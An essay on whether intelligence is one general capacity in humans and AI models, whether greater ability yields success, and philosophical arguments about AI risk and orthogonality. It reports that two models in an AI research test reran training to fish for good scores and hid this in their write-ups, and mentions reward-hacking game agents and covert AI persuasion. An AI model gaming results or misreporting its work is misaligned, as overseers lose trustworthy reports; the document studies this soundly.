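In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests are correlated, a pattern Boring later explained by a common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises what psychologists have found since. A single dimension, the *general factor*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, a standard measure of how much people's scores differ. When psychologists derived general factors from separately constructed sets of tests, the factors had a correlation above 0.95, so the result doesn't depend much on who chose the tests. The general factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

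None of this shows what causes the correlations. Spearman suspected a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small abilities and that any two tests share some of them.

For example, suppose memory, attention and vocabulary are unrelated abilities. One test depends equally on memory and attention, another on attention and vocabulary, and a third on vocabulary and memory. Any two of the tests share one ability, so their correlation is 0.5. A single factor then accounts for (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 67 percent, of the variance in scores. That is more than psychologists usually find in people, even though no one ability affects all three tests.

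Abilities might also strengthen one another. A child who reads well can learn history and science from books, so her scores in all three may rise together even if they started out unrelated.

The general factor describes differences between people, so it doesn't capture the abilities they share. Almost everyone can cross a crowded room without bumping into anyone, so this ability has little effect on how people's scores differ, although engineers have found it very hard to reproduce. A machine could do brilliantly on tests that distinguish between people and still lack abilities that nobody thought to test.

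### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models, using *benchmarks* (standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring) instead of psychological tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. Among the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, one dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

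A single factor explains less of the variance in larger and more varied sets of scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a share of about half, using a broader set of recent benchmarks and estimates for missing scores.

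Not all studies find a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, which is about AI evaluation, contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, with another that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that aren't diverse enough. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds one general factor, but also some correlations between tests that this factor doesn't explain. For example, scores on a general-knowledge benchmark and a set of school mathematics problems correlate more closely than the general factor would predict, probably because the first also contains mathematics.

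Models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. The pattern is at least as strong as it is in people, but the reason for it is less clear.

### Turning many scores into one

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. This is difficult because not all models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks are too easy to distinguish between new models, and few people run new benchmarks on old models.

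Epoch AI's *Methodology* solves this with *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha), and the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. The table compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

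| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, we can compare A with C through B. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15 percent more capability than a score of 130.

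The formula assumes that each model has only one capability that matters, so it would give every model a number even if programming and chemistry had nothing to do with each other. In that case, though, it would fit badly, because a model's number would often be a poor guide to its actual scores. Epoch AI reports that the fit is very good. This is evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, but it covers only abilities that have benchmarks.

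*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to forecast future capabilities and detect sudden accelerations in progress. Such forecasts also assume that what the benchmarks have in common stays the same as models improve.

### Age, size and training data

Scores on any two AI benchmarks will be correlated if the models tested range from old to new, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both grow with age. Epoch AI warns of this effect alongside its own figures, which show a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

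Krakauer tested whether age explains the pattern by subtracting from each score the part that a model's release date would predict. The general factor's share fell from 90 percent to 77 percent. Age therefore explains only some of the pattern, and models that are good for their age at one thing are usually good for their age at others.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers build more specialised systems. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent for models from the next six months, and 64 percent for later models. But the last figure comes from only four models, as he acknowledges. With four models and four tests, even random scores would often give a figure near 60 percent, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

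Model size is a more serious rival explanation. Kearns finds that the general factor in model scores often seems to be a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When he accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappears and several narrower capabilities remain. These capabilities predict scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a rival method that doesn't separate out size.

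Whether this is an objection depends on what the general factor is supposed to be. It counts against the idea of a single mental skill that good models have and bad ones lack. But model size would still be a common cause that raises many abilities together, and developers can increase it deliberately. Because companies buy it, this cause would look more like a resource than a talent.

Shared training data could also produce the correlations. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has absorbed more of this text will know more chemistry and more history without thinking any better, like a student who has read more of an encyclopedia. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on the benchmarks people watch, a practice with no real equivalent in research on human intelligence.

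Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

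Some AI systems have only one ability, while others gain many from training on a single task. AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go but do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

Some evidence favours the contingent world. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second dimension, of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the author called the dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, but this apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI rightly treats this as only a little evidence, since the focus on coding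 may still have improved their mathematics somewhat.

### Where models are uneven

Haznitrama and colleagues, who found the strong general factor in 156 models, also gave ten models some tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, you open boxes until you find the one hiding a token. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and you search again, trying not to open boxes you could have ruled out.

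The hardest part for people was remembering their earlier moves. The models had a full record of their own moves, but several still scored near zero on hard versions of the task that showed the boxes in a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same scene. The eleven human volunteers had no record of their moves and averaged at least 0.88 on the picture versions.

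The order was reversed on a set of written abstract puzzles, where GPT-5 got 54 percent of the multiple-choice questions right and people averaged 43 percent. GPT-5 can't be both above and below the same people on a single scale, so a general factor among models doesn't give us a scale that also covers humans, which "far more intelligent than any human" seems to require. The samples were small, and the newest of these models came out in late 2025, so current models may well do better with pictures.

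AI research is a more important case, because many forecasts of a superintelligence depend on AI systems improving AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results from a test of whether models can make a discovery comparable to one by human researchers. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished their training without seeing the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

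Neither came close. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. At similar training times, and counting only gains within the rules, it achieved 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their working notes show that they recognised this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

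Some newer models had probably seen the paper in training, which made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

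Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and open-ended tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. AI has improved rapidly at the first kind. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which AI agents took on open-ended research questions. The agents managed the engineering, but expert reviewers firmly rejected their papers.

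Two cases and one rediscovery task can't show that the gap is growing, and other evidence points to fast improvement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Still, high benchmark scores don't guarantee competence at messier tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

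### What would count for and against one capacity

A wide spread of results doesn't refute the idea of one capacity, because some tasks are harder than others. For a model with a capability of 150, the index formula predicts a score of 98 percent on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and 2 percent on one with a difficulty of 170, if both have a slope of 0.2. Open-ended research might just be hard in the way the second benchmark is. In that case, models would become good at it as their general capability rose, without any special effort by developers.

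If one capacity were all that mattered, a model that was clearly better than another at programming would never be clearly worse at mathematics. Such reversals are harder to reconcile with a single capacity, and Claudiness is a mild example. The case for a single capacity would weaken if these reversals grew larger and more common, and if several dimensions were needed to predict scores that one now predicts well.

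Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't practised, to see whether the general factor still predicts the results. Hernández-Orallo's letter sequences come close to this, and scores on them agreed fairly well with the index. A stricter version would use many unusual tests chosen in advance and compare models of similar size and age, so that neither size nor age could explain the agreement. Benchmarks that the best models fail tend to attract attention, so the famous ones may make models look more uneven than they are. Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so it is hard for them to say what would be unusual for it.

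An experiment that changed one thing at a time, as Meehl's Martian did, would be better still. Developers could make two copies of a model, train one further on programming alone, and test both on chemistry, translation and chess. If the trained copy did better than the other on all three, that would be strong evidence that something common lies behind these abilities, even if it were only a habit of checking its work. If only its programming improved, the abilities would look separate, however strongly benchmark scores were correlated.

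The existing evidence favours a mixture. Size and broad training raise many abilities together, while some abilities seem to need separate work. Developers may still be able to build very capable machines this way, because a company with enough money can work on every ability it cares about. Epoch AI observes that models could keep improving across the board even in the contingent world, but only while developers kept paying for each improvement.

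Whether one capacity lies behind many abilities matters most for abilities that no developer is trying to produce. If one does, a machine that became superb at programming and science would also become good at deceiving officials or winning allies, even if no one had trained it to. If not, it might stay poor at these things until someone gave it a reason and the means to learn them.

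## Whether greater ability produces the results wanted

A machine skilled at winning allies or deceiving officials would still have to turn that skill into results. If we measure ability separately from success, we can check how closely the two are related. Researchers have done this for people's careers, AI systems that try to change minds, and programmers who work with AI.

### Test scores and careers

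People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to get higher-status jobs and better pay, but the correlations are modest. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) combined many long-running studies that tested people and later recorded their education, jobs and pay. Test scores correlated at a little over 0.4 with occupational status, but only about 0.2 with income. At a correlation of 0.2, if you pick two people at random, the higher scorer will earn more about 56 percent of the time. Parents' social status and school grades predicted success nearly as well as the tests did.

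The link between ability and pay may also weaken among the highest earners. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test for military conscripts. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

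Every extra point on an ability test could raise a typical salary even if the richest people had unremarkable scores, because the very highest incomes might come mostly from luck. To find out whether ability keeps helping, you have to start with people's scores and then look at what happened to them. Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris did this for 48,558 people in the United States and Britain in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021). They found no score beyond which more ability stopped being useful.

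We can't learn much about machines from either finding, because people differ so little from one another. Suppose success is ability plus luck, and luck varies five times as much as ability. The correlation between ability and success is then about 0.2, as it is for income. Consider a machine whose ability is 20 standard deviations above the human average (a standard deviation is a measure of spread, and almost nobody is more than four from the average). If ability kept helping at the same rate that far up, the machine would do better than an average person 99.8 percent of the time. If ability stopped helping beyond four standard deviations, it would do better only 71 percent of the time. Data on people would look almost the same in both cases.

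### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is more relevant to the risk argument, because a machine with no money or authority might get people to act for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then asked again. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

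| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters were in a good position to win. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who came back spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

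The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People's views tended to shift further in conversations with more factual claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. So the human experts were limited largely by how fast they could think and type. McCarthy's definition doesn't settle whether a machine without this limit is more intelligent or just better equipped.

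The effect extended to donations. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so the increase in donations could not be assumed in advance.

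Most of the change in attitudes wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political party needs its supporters to stay persuaded until election day. But a charity keeps a donation even if the donor later has a change of mind, and someone who talks an official into handing over a password needs the official to be convinced for only a minute.

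To change people's opinions, a chatbot also has to get them to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

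So the same kind of system had about ten times as much effect in one setting as in the other. The subject rarely comes up, and the need to be discreet stops a chatbot from piling up arguments, but the experiment didn't measure how much each contributed to the gap. A machine trying to win people over in secret would face both problems. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate.

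Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can already use these systems, but finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies. This is some evidence that it isn't, although a successful covert campaign would also be hard to detect.

### Programmers with AI

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it, so researchers can see where a gain in ability is lost. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

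| Stage | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180 percent rise in commits led to a 30 percent rise in releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of ability, since a bad programmer can write a lot of them, but the gains also shrink in the later stages.

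Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by *weak links*. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is little use without more of that work. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0 would mean not at all. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what 0.25 implies:

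output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

The −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. One unit of code and one of review give one unit of output. Doubling only the code raises output to 1.21. Ten times the code raises it to just under 1.26, and no amount of code can raise it past 1.26. Doubling both code and review doubles the output.

Data from inside companies also suggest that review limits the gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and compared those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 30 percent. The number of finished tasks showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent code back for changes more often.

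Releasing more software does not necessarily mean that people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

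Some of these bottlenecks exist because people choose to keep them. For example, a firm could let AI review the code it writes. The researchers told MIT Sloan that they expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks (*AI boosts worker productivity*), but customers' attention is harder to automate.

### Adams's argument from hardness

Some limits might remain no matter how capable the machine is. Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI research lab from its start in 2013, argues that computer science has already found them. In his essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), he calls worries about superintelligence "at best not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures". He blames the word "intelligence", which he says has no technical meaning that anyone could use to prove theorems about it.

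That claim goes too far, since Leike and Hutter proved several theorems about universal intelligence, though their results give little reason to think the measure is sound. Adams's positive argument doesn't depend on the claim. *Computational complexity theory* classifies problems by how much time and memory any possible method would need to solve them. A problem that is hard in this sense is hard for every solver, however clever.

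One of his examples is packing a bag with the most valuable selection of items that stays within a weight limit. With 60 items there are about 10^18 selections, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 37 years. With 100 items it would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods help a lot, but no known method is fast on every such problem. The problem belongs to a large family called *NP-complete*, and a fast general method for any member would give a fast method for all of them.

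Adams concludes that hard problems constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people. He also suggests using hard problems to build barriers against AI, much as cryptographers design codes that nobody can break without solving a hard problem.

### Proved limits and assumed ones

Some limits provably apply to every solver, however capable. If you encrypt a message with a random key as long as the message and use the key only once, every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text. No amount of thinking will recover the original from that text, though someone could still steal the key. Theorists have also proved that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board.

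The limit Adams relies on most is that NP-complete problems have no fast general method. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Adams acknowledges that it is unproven, and adds that all serious researchers believe it.

In October 2026, six months after Adams's essay, an OpenAI model refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned puzzles in which you must set a list of switches on or off to satisfy a set of conditions. It held that the time any method needs on the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. Theorists had used it to show that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the refutation doesn't show that P = NP.

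It doesn't directly help anyone solve a real puzzle either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer's memory could hold a puzzle that large.

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published the following month, show the same gap between theory and practice. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and certain questions about which points lie close together seem very hard to answer. Engineers have built codes on these questions because they expect such codes to withstand quantum computers. The American standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save time and space. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*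 that the best practical attacks make no use of that structure, so these lattices are no easier for them than any others.

An AI model at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits the lattice's structure. The running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the lattice's *degree* n, one measure of its size, increases. This needn't break anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(100 × (log₂ n)²).

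| Degree n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^6,400 steps |
| 1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 steps | 2^40,000 steps |

The new attack is far better for the large lattice but far worse for the small one. The standards use degrees between 256 and 1,024.

A panel of cryptographers reached the same conclusion about the real attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two main standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are already hopeless. But the group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon and recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a code that fails.

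Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for codes that use such lattices. A failed search by a very capable model is evidence, but not proof, that a problem is hard.

Both episodes partly support Adams, since the practical barriers held, but they also weaken his contrast between "settled theorems" and vague intuitions about intelligence. Most of the barriers he has in mind depend on problems that no attack has solved so far, and AI systems have shown that experts were wrong about how hard two kinds of problem are in the long run.

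### Hard in general, easy where it counts

Hardness theorems usually concern the worst cases of a problem, and often only exact answers. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues from this that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. That is too dismissive, since much of the internet's security depends on hard problems, but the point about worst cases is right.

In the bag example, finding the very best selection may be impractical, but a known method gets within 1 percent of the best value in a manageable time, whatever the items are. A commenter on *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* adds that a language model could recognise the type of problem and call a specialised program instead of working out the answer itself.

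Protein folding is a similar case. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold is intractable in general, yet AI systems now predict the shapes of many natural proteins well. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* attributes this to the structure of evolved proteins, which lets a system fill in the gaps between known examples, and notes that nobody has solved the general problem. That is fair, but a biologist studying a human disease can do a great deal with predictions for natural proteins.

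Codes are different because a key with 99 percent of its digits right may reveal nothing, and because cryptographers try to choose problems that are hard in nearly every case. Hardness is therefore a real barrier to a machine that has to break a well-designed code, but a much weaker one if the machine can find a bug in the software or trick someone who has the key.

Computational hardness limits the machine's opponents too. *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, by reggieraye, lists scheduling, optimal planning and simulation among the practical problems that face such limits. A general who can't compute the best possible plan can still win with a better plan than the enemy's. Perfect chess on ever larger boards is provably infeasible for everyone, yet chess programs beat every human player. Adams's argument is a good reply to anyone who imagines an all-powerful machine, but the success claim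 requires only a machine that can outdo us.

### How far ability and success come apart

In these studies, greater ability generally brought more success, but often much less than the gain in ability would suggest, and sometimes no measurable improvement. These shortfalls have different causes. The AI persuaders beat the debaters because they weren't bound by a human limit on speed. The programmers' extra code had to be reviewed by humans, whom a firm could replace if it trusted the AI enough. The covert chatbot's success depended on what its users wanted to talk about, and greater ability wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

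In all of these studies, people set the AI's task and controlled the conditions. None tested whether a machine with its own goal would find a way around the bottleneck, so they measure how much ability contributes to success when the obstacles remain.

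## Two meanings of intelligence, and the argument restated without the word

The AI risk argument would fail if "intelligence" meant one ability in one step and a different ability in the next, even if greater ability always brought success. Philosophers call this mistake *equivocation*. An example is the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore no feather is dark. Both premises are true, but "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "not dark" in the second.

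### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the risk argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Together, these premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses. People who argue that a superintelligence would escape our control mean something like a human mind, only much better at everything, which Müller and Cannon call *general intelligence*. People who argue that a superintelligence could have any goal mean skill at finding ways to reach whatever goal it has, which they call *instrumental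 intelligence*.

A general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might decide this is a waste of time and stop. So if both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the premise about goals.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the one about control. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version. On the usual account, it might realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They see no principled reason to allow the first kind of thought and exclude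 the second.

They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This example seems to work against their argument. The general gives up one goal to serve another, winning the war, which she hasn't questioned. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go could likewise take up and drop plans about banks and electricity.

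In an online discussion of the paper, Müller and Cannon told readers that a machine would need fairly general intelligence to threaten humanity, and that so much generality would rule out its having just any goal. They also took the premise about goals to mean that a machine can't consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than one full of pain. One reader answered, rightly, that the premise doesn't mean this, since a machine could consider any idea without being motivated by it. Another reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI claim only that a superintelligence could be out of control. Müller and Cannon had meant that it definitely would be, and their one concession was that the argument may not need the stronger claim.

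### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. His imaginary paperclip maximizer does all its thinking to get more paperclips, even when it agrees to give up its goal in exchange for a mountain of paperclips. He finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental.

He goes through four ways a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but never do so. It might reflect without changing its goals, or change them and then fail to act on the new ones. He rules out inability to reflect by definition, because people can reflect on their goals and a superintelligence can do any mental work that people can. He also rules out failure to act on new goals by definition, because he defines an AI's goal as what it acts to achieve.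 He thinks a superintelligence might well reflect sometimes, but he expects that reflection would rarely change its goals, because the machine would judge any new goal by its current one.

He answers that the Go machine can consider a claim without accepting it. A more intelligent machine is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, provided it doesn't affect the games, and a clever machine won't think it is. If "bad" means "reducing pleasure and increasing suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about suffering.

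Häggström makes a good case that a machine's reasoning about means could range as widely as any human reasoning. But an ability that helps someone reach a goal can also change that goal. A man who takes up running to lose weight may come to love running for its own sake. So even if every mental ability can serve a goal, it doesn't follow that the goal will stay the same as the abilities grow.

### Whether moral knowledge would change a machine's goals

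Häggström admits that his reasoning fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey. He calls this a tall order but gives it some probability, so it lowers his estimate of the risk, though not to zero.

Even a perfectly moral machine might kill us all. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's book in which only pleasure has moral value. A machine that knew this and acted on it might replace us with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

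*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, reports a 2020 survey on the views behind this idea. Among philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, about 65 percent leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 percent towards the view that moral judgements always motivate. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because Dung says that believers in objective moral truths are more likely to deny that moral judgements always motivate.

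Dung argues that we wouldn't be safe even if both views were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any pull to follow it. Philosophers who think moral judgements always motivate don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a machine might say that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips. On this view the machine would be insincere, but it would still be killing people.

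According to Dung, to refute the premise about goals, a critic must show that a system needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar claim. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, and that evolved intelligence therefore has built-in values.

That may be true of animals, but developers make AI systems differently. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score that its developers choose, and they can choose almost any score. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended, and they do it very well. In these cases, skill and goal do seem independent. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any score to train a system that copes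 with a wide range of complicated real-world tasks, and whether his point applies to systems trained in other ways.

### Whether the repair leads to a tautology

Häggström also explains why his paperclip maximizer would succeed. He writes that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is just what it needs, "because achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". He seems to avoid equivocation by making the success claim true by definition.

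But "instrumental intelligence" also has two meanings. When Bostrom states the premise about goals, he means the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out how to reach a goal. Legg and Hutter's informal definition, which Müller and Cannon treat as the same idea, is about achieving goals. A prisoner can be brilliant at working out how to reach his goals but unable to achieve them because he is locked in a cell. The table shows what happens to each premise if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout.

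| What "intelligence" means | Could it go with any goal? | Would a superintelligence escape human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Success in this world at whatever the system aims for | The definition rules out only goals that nobody can reach. | Yes, by definition, if its goal requires escaping. |
| Skill at working out how to reach a goal | Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that it could. | Needs evidence |
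| Every mental ability people have, including reflection on goals | Depends on whether reflection changes goals | Needs evidence |

Häggström can avoid both faults by using "intelligence" to mean only skill at working out how to reach a goal. His reply to Müller and Cannon requires nothing more. He would then have to give up the quick explanation of why the machine would succeed, and show that such skill would be enough to beat people trying to stop it.

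He would also have to say in advance what counts as "a high enough level". If a level counts as high enough only when the machine gets its way, no failure could refute him. His claim would be a forecast if he said, for example, that a machine that beats every human strategist in a given set of tests would also be able to escape human control.

### Thinking as one tool among many

Magnus Vinding's 2017 blog post *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* similarly distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals, and treats the first as only one part of the second. In reply to the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions, Vinding says that a clever head with no arms or legs couldn't escape from a lion, and could only think of the tools it would have liked to have. In his view, humans came to dominate other animals because they combined a brain able to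 absorb culture with upright walking, vocal cords and skilful hands, and then built up tools over many generations.

Vinding compares the ability to achieve goals to a country's gross domestic product. GDP is a single, informative number, but it has countless causes, and we don't worry that it will suddenly explode once it passes some level. He suspects that people expect an explosion of intelligence because they imagine it as one special thing inside the head.

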